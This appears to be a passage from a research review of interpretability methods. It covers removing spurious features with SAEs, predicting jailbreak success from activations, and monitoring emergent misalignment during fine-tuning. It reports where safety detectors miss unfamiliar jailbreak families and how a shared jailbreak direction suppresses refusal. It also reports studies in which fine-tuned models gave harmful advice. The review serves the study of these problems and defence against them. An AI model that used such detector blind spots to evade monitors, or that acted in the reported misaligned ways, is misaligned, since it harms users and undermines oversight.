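Marks and colleagues also describe SHIFT as a way to remove unintended signals without knowing beforehand what those signals are. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because they built the dataset around gender and then judged the features themselves. Gender is also an easy cue to recognise. Anyone who sees that a classifier of professors and nurses responds to "she" will suspect a problem. They have harder cases in mind too, such as data in which the examples of each class come from a different source. If most X-rays of sick patients came from one hospital, a feature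 for that hospital's scanner might look like a harmless detail of the image, or like a sign of disease.

Nobody forecast the classifier's error rate on the unfamiliar groups. Assuming that it used only gender would have led to a forecast of 0% accuracy, but its accuracy was about 25%. The indirect effects might have supported a better estimate, since they measure how much of the classifier's confidence depended on the 55 irrelevant features and how much on the other 12. If someone had written down an estimate beforehand, the experiment would have tested whether the circuit describes the fault accurately as well as whether removing the features helps.

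Two controls would also strengthen the evidence. The first would ablate 55 of the 67 features at random, to show how much the human judgements contributed. The second would give the judge a classifier with no spurious cue and count how many useful features the judge removes. *UNMASK* (2026) includes something like the second control, but looks for cues in the text instead of in SAE features. It generates simple true-or-false rules about the wording, then checks whether removing the pattern each rule describes changes a classifier's predictions. On a sentiment task, it found no cue that the classifier relied on, and correcting for the candidate cues anyway did not help.

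*UNMASK* needs no human annotation, so it is an obvious alternative to SHIFT when a cue has a simple form, such as a pronoun. It corrects a classifier by using its rules to sort the training examples into groups and then reweighting them. This requires some examples that break the link between the cue and the label, and the professor-and-nurse training set had none.

### Replacing the person with a probe

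Reading dozens of features by hand is slow, and different people may judge them differently. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated SHIFT so they could use it to compare SAEs. They applied it to Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 30 times as many parameters.

Their classifier reads the output of a single SAE, so a feature's contribution is easy to calculate:

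score = (d · P) × (average weight on texts with the concept − average weight on other texts)

Here d is the feature's direction, P is the probe's list of weights, and d · P is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the probe's output. Suppose that amount is 0.5, and the feature's average activation is 3 in women's biographies and 1 in men's. The score is then 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1. A feature that is equally active in both groups scores zero, however strongly it affects the probe's output.

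In one version, the researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge which of the biased classifier's highest-scoring features were unrelated to the profession. They showed it the five passages where each feature was most active and the five words the feature most promoted. They adjusted the instructions on 60 examples they had labelled by hand. The model's agreement with the human labels was then 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This version keeps the logic of SHIFT, since judging the features requires knowing only what the task is.

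In the other version, the researchers train a second probe to predict gender, then ablate the features with the highest scores for that probe, without using a judge. This version is much faster, and the language model also rates most of the features it selects as interpretable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a later suite of tests for SAEs, adopted this version under the name spurious correlation removal (SCR).

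With this change, someone must name gender as the problem and supply gender labels. The labelled texts must also include some female professors or male nurses, because a gender probe and a profession probe would learn the same thing from the original training data. SHIFT was designed for situations where nobody has such data. Karvonen and colleagues noted in 2024 that choosing features with a gender probe corresponds to the feature skyline, which Marks and colleagues had included only as a reference. SCR therefore measures whether an SAE separates a known cue from the rest of the activation. A high score is useful if someone has already identified the cue, but it isn't evidence that the features would have revealed it.

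### Results on larger models

SAEBench widened the test to eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the cue. The other four are pairs of Amazon product categories, such as books and CDs, with the review's sentiment as the cue. The score is the average share of the gap closed across the pairs after ablating a fixed number of features.

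Most of the 2026 scores for larger models are well below the 0.86 that SHIFT achieved on its single pair. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured four widely used SAEs at seven settings, from 2 to 500 ablated features. The best score was 0.41, for a Gemma-2-2B SAE with about 16,000 features. An SAE for the same model with about 65,000 features reached 0.36. The best score for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.24.

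These figures don't show that SHIFT itself fails on larger models. Marks and colleagues ablated features at many points in the network after a person had inspected them, while SCR ablates a fixed number of features from one SAE at one layer. SCR will therefore have more trouble removing a cue that the model represents in several layers or that an SAE spreads over hundreds of features. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR scores fell for most types of SAE as dictionaries grew. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept such as gender into many narrower features, so ablating a small set removes only part of the concept. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. Its scores usually improved with dictionary size on Gemma-2-2B, but its advantage did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

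Finding candidate features in a large model also takes a lot of computation, because gradient methods need extra passes through the network. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the gradients with a regression that predicts the label from SAE features and penalises the use of many features. The features left with non-zero weights form the end of the circuit. On a test of generalisation to unfamiliar data, they report accuracy comparable to existing methods with much less computation. Someone still has to decide which of these features are irrelevant. The regression also uses only correlations between activations, so it gives weaker evidence than ablation that the model depends on a feature.

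### Whether the benchmark measures good features

If SCR is a sound measure, an SAE that represents the model's features more accurately should score higher. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that scores on this kind of test rose on average as they trained their SAEs, reaching 85% of their final value after a tenth of the training. Chanin trained four SAEs for much longer and found that SCR declined during training with 500 features ablated, and declined for two of the four SAEs with 10 ablated. A researcher relying on SCR would have concluded that further training was making those SAEs worse.

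A falling score might still be correct, and this can't be checked directly in a language model because nobody knows its true features. Chanin therefore also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations, made by adding together features from a known set of 16,384, and compared each SAE's directions with the true ones. The table shows the rank correlation between SCR and this measure of accuracy, alongside the scores of the larger Gemma SAE.

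| Features ablated | SCR score, Gemma-2-2B SAE | Correlation of SCR with true accuracy, artificial data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.35 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 0.36 | −0.15 |
| 500 | 0.35 | −0.64 |

SCR tracks SAE quality fairly well when it ablates 10 features, but with 50 or more, better SAEs tend to score lower. The scores on Gemma are highest in the range where the benchmark is least reliable, so choosing the setting with the best score would be a mistake. Even at 10 features, the correlation between score and SAE quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data.

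Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and with 10 features ablated it scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be partly because the number of ablations was fixed. In a perfect SAE, one or two features carry the cue, so ablating the other eight or nine can only remove other information. A poorer SAE may spread the cue over ten features and lose less other information.

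SCR scores also vary with the random seed. When the test is repeated on the same SAE with different seeds, the score changes enough that a difference between two single runs is unreliable if it is below 0.031 with 10 features ablated, or below 0.086 with 500. When Chanin trained four similar types of SAE three times each, a different type scored highest in each repetition at the 10-feature setting. The metric does depend on having meaningful directions, since shuffling the directions of an SAE's features lowered its score from 0.21 to about zero. But Chanin advises researchers not to use SCR for evaluating SAEs.

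*Aligned Training* (2026) and Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, still use tests of this kind as evidence that their SAEs are more useful in practice. Such results show that a classifier became more accurate after the ablation. Chanin's findings concern whether that accuracy also measures how well the SAE has captured the model's features.

The same point applies to the original SHIFT result, which measured accuracy directly and doesn't depend on SCR. But a developer can't predict from a dictionary's quality whether removing features will repair a new classifier. On the artificial data, a more accurate dictionary sometimes made the repair less effective.

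### Older ways to erase a known cue

When gender labels are available, researchers can use them to estimate the directions that carry gender and remove those directions from the activations, which is simpler than using an SAE. LEACE, one such method, aims to prevent any linear probe from recovering the removed concept. Marks and colleagues left methods of this kind out of their comparison because they need labelled data in which gender does not perfectly predict profession. That reason does not apply to SCR, which needs such data too, but Karvonen and colleagues said in 2024 that they were only trying to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on the best erasure methods.

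*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) tested LEACE and similar methods on the full collection of biographies, which covers 28 professions. It measured bias as the difference between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier identified correctly. LEACE reduced this gap from 14.2 to 12.1 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2 points. When the researchers retrained the classifier, the gap was 13.1 points with LEACE and 12.9 with another method, SAL, and the methods showed no statistically significant difference.

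SHIFT's repair was much closer to complete than LEACE's, but the two methods were correcting different faults. Gender is a weaker clue across the 28 professions than in the professor-and-nurse data, so erasing it has less to correct. The remaining gap may come from real differences in how men's and women's biographies describe their work, which would persist without the pronouns. Researchers would have to run both methods on the same model and data to learn whether SAE features remove a cue better than LEACE does. Results on all 28 professions would also be more informative about ordinary classifiers than results from a training set where gender predicts profession without exception.

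### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong rule. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an attempt to stop a model from learning it. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Researchers choose directions that represent an unwanted concept and delete the part of each activation that lies along them:

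h_new = h − U·Uᵀ·h

The columns of U are the chosen directions. If an activation is (3, 5) and the first number carries the concept, the deletion changes it to (0, 5). In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) explain that the deletion applies both when the model computes its output and when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the settings. The model therefore can't use the concept to fit the examples, so training is less likely to strengthen it.

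CAFT requires a researcher to understand more than SHIFT does, because the researcher has to choose the directions before the model has learned the fault. In choosing them, the researcher predicts what the model would otherwise learn from the training data. As with gender, though, researchers have tested CAFT mainly on unwanted traits they already knew about.

According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Casademunt and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) about tenfold in two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. The method required SAEs for each model and a person to interpret the features, and nobody had shown that it would work on models of other sizes and families.

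A method can reduce misbehaviour without being selective. Riché and colleagues point out that setting the learning rate to zero would prevent the misbehaviour too, because the model would learn nothing. They therefore compared CAFT with other methods in nine setups where the training data teach both a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one setup, they translated reckless advice about extreme sports into French and used it to train Qwen2.5-7B. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming more harmful in general.

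The rival methods work differently. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad examples, training should change the model's normal behaviour less. Preventative steering has the same aim but pushes the activations towards the trait during training. In their own method, inoculation adapters, Riché and colleagues train the model with a small add-on that already has the trait, then remove the add-on.

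On average, inoculation prompting, preventative steering and the adapters offered better trade-offs than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. But results varied greatly between setups, and the margins of error were wide. The comparison also favoured inoculation prompting and preventative steering. In four of the nine setups, the researchers tried several versions of each and counted the best, but they list only one version of CAFT.

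Three more of the nine comparisons used traits that an instruction couldn't reliably produce. One was writing French in a cipher that the model did not yet know, and another was hate speech that it normally refused to write. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods here. CAFT did slightly better, preventative steering worked in two of the three, and the adapters worked in all of them.

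The simplest methods need no internal features. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites a result in which inoculation prompting cut misbehaviour from about 20% to 3% in GPT-4.1-mini, a model whose internals are not public. But Riché and colleagues found that prompts resembling the training instruction, or even contradicting it, could still bring out the unwanted trait. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends early stopping, which means ending training before the misbehaviour develops. Developers can do this on any model without identifying the unwanted concept in its internals, but they have to test the model's behaviour during training to know when to stop.

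## Predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed

People keep inventing new jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. Developers can't remove every weakness before releasing a model, so researchers have looked for signs in the model's activations that a jailbreak will succeed.

Predicting jailbreaks can mean predicting whether a prompt is an attack, whether the attack will work on a particular model, or how vulnerable the model is overall. A method can do well at one of these and badly at another, because many attacks fail. The monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) detects attacks by their effects instead of their wording. With false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output, but only 81.5% of all attempts.

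### Probes for success

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. They applied 35 known attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They give the total as 10,800 attempts, although 300 × 35 is 10,500. They used HarmBench's automatic grader to classify each response as harmful or not.

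The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Some probes were linear, and others were small neural networks, which can combine activations in more complicated ways. The test sets contained equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probes were right more than 80% of the time for three models and at least 70% for the other two. This is a run-time prediction, but it comes early enough to block the answer.

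The training and test prompts used the same 35 jailbreak methods, so a probe could do well by detecting which method was used, much as an error predictor can do well by detecting hard tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the median success rate across methods was 4% and the highest was 40%. If two methods had these success rates and were tried equally often, a predictor given only the method would reach 76% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of successes and failures. Kirch and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing, which is much easier to beat.

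As with the lira questions, a balanced test set makes warnings look more reliable than they would be in practice. The last column of the table shows how many of a probe's warnings would be right at each model's median success rate if the probe correctly classified 80% of successes and 80% of failures.

| Model | Median success rate | Rate for the most successful method | Share of warnings that would be right |
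|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 35% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 40% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | over 60% | 31% |
| Ministral-8B | 26% | over 90% | 58% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because, at Llama-3.1-8B's median success rate, a predictor that expected every attempt to fail would be right 96% of the time without identifying a single successful jailbreak. False alarms on failed attempts might not matter much, since an operator loses little by blocking an attack that would have failed anyway. False alarms on harmless prompts would matter more, but the 300 requests were all harmful, so the experiment didn't measure how often they would occur.

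### Holding out an attack method

To see whether the probes would work on a new kind of attack, Kirch and colleagues trained them on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each method. Mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and accuracy on individual methods was often worse than guessing. Few probes exceeded 80%. Results were consistently better for the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training.

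A probe can do worse than guessing if it relies on a signal that predicts the opposite outcome in the new data. Suppose a signal usually accompanies success for the nine methods used to train the probe, but for a tenth method it appears in 10 of 50 successful attempts and 40 of 50 failed ones. A probe that predicts success whenever the signal appears would be right about 10 successes and 10 failures, an accuracy of 20%. Reversing its predictions would give 80%, but nobody would know to do that without first collecting results for the new method. Accuracy can also fall below 50% because the test set is unbalanced. If only 30% of the new attempts succeed, a probe that predicts success every time scores 30%.

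Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features. They add that a universal feature might still exist in a form their probes can't detect.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found more in common between attacks. They studied 25 types of jailbreak on four models. For each type that worked well, they computed a vector:

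v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation for the same request without it)

All the vectors for a given model pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting a vector from the model's activations as it answered. Whichever jailbreak type the vector came from, the average success rate across types fell from 100% to below 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57% and 71%.

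Research on refusal also suggests a shared mechanism. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of such directions spanning up to five dimensions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Cosine similarities between the directions were again typically 0.4 to 0.6. But strengthening any one of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Using SAEs, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many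 kinds of refusal and others specific to one kind.

These results are compatible with the failure of the probes on new methods. Imagine that each attack type's vector is the sum of a common part c and a specific part s:

v = c + s

If each jailbreak type's vector is the sum of a shared part c and a type-specific part s of equal length, and each s is perpendicular to c and to every other s, the cosine similarity between any two types' vectors is 0.5. Subtracting one type's vector from another type's activations would remove c, which might be enough to restore refusal. A probe that predicts success needs a feature that differs between attacks that work and attacks that fail. If c appears in both, the probe has to rely on the type-specific parts, and a new type of jailbreak has a different s.

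This simplified picture fits another of Ball and colleagues' results. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks lowered the internal signal of harmfulness, but the size of the reduction had no clear relationship with how often a jailbreak worked. An intervention can therefore work on many attacks without being a good predictor of which ones will succeed.

### Measuring harm instead of success

A model can comply with a request even when it internally represents that request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high, while others sometimes lead the model to represent a harmful request as harmless. *HARC* (2026) also reports that attack types differ in which of the two signals they suppress.

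A probe can detect harmful prompts accurately and still be a poor predictor of whether a jailbreak will succeed. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), the average harm score was 0.975 for harmful prompts the model complied with under attack, 0.966 for harmful prompts it refused without the attack, and 0.055 for harmless prompts. The first two scores are similar partly because the probe measured activations that the attack could not affect. With a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The harm score separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best layer.

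*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that harm scores tended to rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. AUROC was under 0.5 in five to seven of the seven tests on Llama, depending on which grader was used to judge success. One possible reason is that a strong harmfulness signal makes refusal more likely. An operator who reviewed the highest scores first would tend to reach successful jailbreaks after failed ones.

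The choice of grader matters for the success probes too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked 40 responses that HarmBench's grader had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. Kirch and colleagues report that the grader agreed well with human judgments on their data. But if their labels had a similar problem, their probes would partly predict whether a response sounds compliant.

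*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) tried to examine the mechanism more directly by comparing Llama-2-7B's circuit for a harmless prompt with its circuit for a related attack. Across 30 pairs of prompts, one measure of how much the paths through the circuit changed correlated with success at 0.46. However, only four attacks succeeded, and three other measures showed no significant relationship. Within one type of attack, a threshold on the path measure separated all four successes from all seven failures, but the researchers had derived the threshold from those same 11 results. They then tested 500 new pairs, and 42 of the attacks succeeded. The path measure was zero for every pair because the harmless and harmful prompts had too little in common for their circuits to share any paths.

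### Detecting attacks from unfamiliar families

Most work on internal monitors tests only whether they can detect that a prompt is harmful or an attack. High scores are easy to get when the test prompts resemble the training prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), for example, reports that jailbreaks become reliably separable from harmless prompts in a model's early layers. But its training and test jailbreaks came from the same collection, and it leaves other attack families to future work.

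In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes classified requests as harmful or harmless with about 99% accuracy on familiar datasets. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, accuracy ranged from 0% to 43%, where 0% means that the probe classified every request as harmless. A classifier based on word counts usually exceeded 95% on the familiar datasets, so high accuracy there didn't require any understanding of harm.

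Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content of some requests with harmless content and kept the sentence structure. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the new requests as harmful. After they reworded these requests to change their structure, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless in the combinations tested. The probes had apparently learned how people phrase harmful requests in those datasets.

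David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work by Fomin that found a smaller drop, with AUROC 0.08 to 0.16 lower on datasets left out of training than on familiar ones. In their own experiment, on 13 datasets and three models, they added a short instruction after the user's text asking the model to classify the input, and applied the probe at that instruction. This raised average AUROC on left-out datasets by up to about 0.04. On two of the models, naming the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the improvement in ranking came from asking for a classification rather than from describing an attack.

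Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, while AUROC depends only on ranking. If a probe gives a new family of attacks lower scores than the old ones, it may flag none of the new attacks even though it ranks them above most harmless prompts.

Tehabsim and colleagues show how large this difference can be. They tested four internal detectors on four models and twelve families of jailbreak, with thresholds set on prompts from real chatbot users. For each model, the table shows the internal detector that caught the most attacks at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The MTK detector compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. All figures are averages over the twelve families.

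| Model | Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% target | Caught at 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 0.881 | 28.6% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | MTK | 0.912 | 36.9% | 55.4% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can thus miss nearly two thirds of attacks. Results for individual attack families were sometimes much worse. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for the SAA family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks at the 5% target. This can happen if, for example, every attack in a family scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks.

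Thresholds also transferred badly. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold using a curated set of harmless instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms, but MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users.

Adding SAA-like prompts to MTK's reference set raised detection of SAA on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA itself from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. A developer who patches a detector after each new attack would therefore have to retest it on all the old ones.

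Flagging text that a language model rates as improbable, a simpler method that doesn't examine activations, sometimes did better. At the 1% target, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. But its average detection rate across all attack families was only 8.5% to 17.1%, so it would work better as an addition to the internal detectors than as a replacement. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the performance of internal detectors also varies widely between attacks in models that process images. Its method did well on several attack families but was weaker than a gradient-based detector on another.

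Another baseline treats each of the model's own refusals as a warning and counts how many harmful and harmless prompts the model refuses. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set the thresholds of internal monitors so that they flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At those thresholds, the monitors identified harmful prompts no better than the refusals did. A monitor could still be useful if it caught different harmful prompts, especially ones the model would answer, but an overall detection rate doesn't show whether it does.

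### Predicting how vulnerable a model is

The median success rate in Kirch and colleagues' experiment ranged from 2% to 26% across models, so success depends on the model as well as the attack. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether internal similarity predicts which models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. For each of 20 open models, they recorded activations on 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt. They counted two models as similar if these sets of neighbours overlapped.

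Angell and colleagues also ran 10,329 attack prompts on every model and measured how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on another. AUROC was never low for highly similar models, but it was also high for some dissimilar pairs. Similarity and AUROC were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The researchers compared models at the layer that best predicted transfer, so the attack results influenced the similarity measure. Similar models may also come from the same developer, in which case the developer's name might predict part of the result.

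Tests of behaviour alone can estimate a model's overall vulnerability to jailbreaks with few queries. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) studied 79 models, including commercial ones whose activations outsiders can't examine. They sent each model a small random sample of queries and converted the answers into vectors with a separate text-analysis model. They then mapped the models by how much their answers differed. They predicted a new model's jailbreak success rate on the full set of 2,622 queries by comparing its position with those of models they had already tested, and combined this prediction with the share of the sampled queries that had succeeded.

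In 200 random splits, Helm and colleagues used 50 models to make predictions about the other 29. The combined method identified the most vulnerable quarter with a PR-AUC of 0.94 using 50 queries per model and 0.84 using 10. A random ranking would score about 0.25.

With 50 queries, combining the map with the success rate on those queries reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points compared with using the success rate alone. With five queries, it reduced the error by about 5 points, because five results are too few to estimate the success rate reliably. Maps based on harmless questions predicted vulnerability about as well as those based on a typical category of harmful ones.

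Helm and colleagues' main measure counted almost any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak, although an AI grader ranked the models similarly. Their method also predicts an average success rate over a known collection of attacks. It can't identify which prompt will succeed, and a model with a low predicted rate could still be vulnerable to a kind of attack missing from the collection.

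## Forecasting what further training will do to a model

Developers often fine-tune an existing model for a new job, and the extra training can change behaviour unrelated to that job. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described the best-known case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained a security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% before the training. The rate for GPT-4.1 was about 50%. When a user wrote only that they felt bored, one fine-tuned model suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy.

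This effect, called emergent misalignment, is hard to foresee from the training examples. GPT-4o did not develop it when the answers contained secure code, or when they contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. A developer who checked only the code in the answers could not have told the harmful insecure-code dataset from the harmless one. The effect surprised the researchers who discovered it, so it is a good test of whether internal features can reveal what training will do.

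### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it can extract a vector automatically from a written description of the trait. The model processes the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to do the opposite. The vector is the difference between the two average activations, h₊ and h₋, usually scaled to length one:

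d = (h₊ − h₋) / ‖h₊ − h₋‖

Researchers can then measure how far training has moved the model along this direction:

shift = (h_after − h_before) · d

Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) under instructions to be evil and (1, 1) under instructions to be kind. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If training moves the model's average activation on neutral questions from (2, 2) to (3, 4), a change of (1, 2), the shift towards evil is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

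The same direction can screen data before training. Researchers run the training examples through the original model and measure how far its activations on the answers point along d. This is a strong design for testing a forecast because nobody can adjust the measurement to fit the failures of a model that doesn't exist yet.

The main limitation is that someone has to name the trait first. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of text for teaching the model Qwen3.6-27B false facts. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for every fact, and the researchers did not consider it a clean sign of misalignment. They would not expect the same signal in text written another way. They also note that checking eight fixed traits cannot identify a dataset whose harm nobody anticipated, which is the case that matters most in practice.

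A vector for one trait is not much use for preventing another. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), steering with vectors for other traits during training did little to stop a model from becoming evil. The standard method can't produce a vector for some traits, although *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that researchers can sometimes borrow one from a related version of the model.

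### Monitoring a model during training

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether vectors of this kind can detect emergent misalignment as it develops. They extracted vectors for seven traits from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. They then fine-tuned each model on several datasets and, every ten training steps, measured the shift along all seven vectors on 115 neutral prompts.

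The researchers trained a predictor on four of the datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from these shifts, then tested it on three other datasets. They counted a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The table compares predictors that use the seven traits with predictors that use other inputs, including a single "evil" vector made in the style of Chen and colleagues. A random forest is a predictor that can combine its inputs in complicated ways. False alarms are given as a share of the safe checkpoints.

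| Input | Type of predictor | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait vectors | Random forest | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait vectors | Linear | 0.936 | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" vector | Linear | 0.939 | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change in activations | Random forest | 0.959 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | Linear | 0.873 | 31.8% | 19.9% |
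| Training loss | Random forest | 0.763 | 47.0% | 15.9% |

A random forest using the seven traits did best by a wide margin. A linear predictor using the same traits ranked checkpoints no better than the single "evil" vector did. The size of the change in activations, which requires no named trait, ranked checkpoints slightly better than those two but missed many dangerous ones at the chosen threshold.

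The traits do seem to matter for the best result. The random forest missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints when seven random directions replaced them. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on good and bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, training on good answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on bad ones, but the predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. The monitor's predictions therefore depended on more than how far the activations moved.

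The monitor rarely gave advance warning, though. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised its first alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five false alarms came from runs that became dangerous later, so they were arguably early warnings. But for most runs the monitor was a substitute for testing the model's behaviour that took fewer resources. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it to decide when to run the full tests.

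The monitor also needs examples of the failure. When the researchers removed both the harmful-advice datasets and the extreme-sports data from its training, it missed 68.0% of dangerous checkpoints. The random forest missed all dangerous checkpoints when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when the new training began.

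A single misalignment rate may be too crude a target for prediction. Across the 104 combinations of model and dataset in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models with similar overall rates could behave very differently, and a low rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. A monitor trained to predict the overall rate could miss such a change.

Another proposed internal signal has held up less well. Earlier work reported that the weights of a small trainable add-on, called an adapter, change direction suddenly when misalignment appears. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on risky financial advice showed this change after about 200 steps, but not again when the researchers switched to safe advice and then back to risky advice. They conclude that signals of this kind don't consistently track misaligned behaviour. The model also seemed to recover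 after only 40 safe examples and to resist further bad training, but this depended on the safe answers being much longer. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

An alternative to forecasting is to test behaviour throughout training. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, so stopping there would have sacrificed little of that learning. Betley and colleagues were less optimistic about early stopping, because their Qwen models' coding skill continued to improve after misalignment had begun to rise. Either way, a developer who wants a warning before the behaviour changes needs evidence other than behavioural tests.

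### The toxic persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind emergent misalignment without choosing a trait first. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They compared each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.

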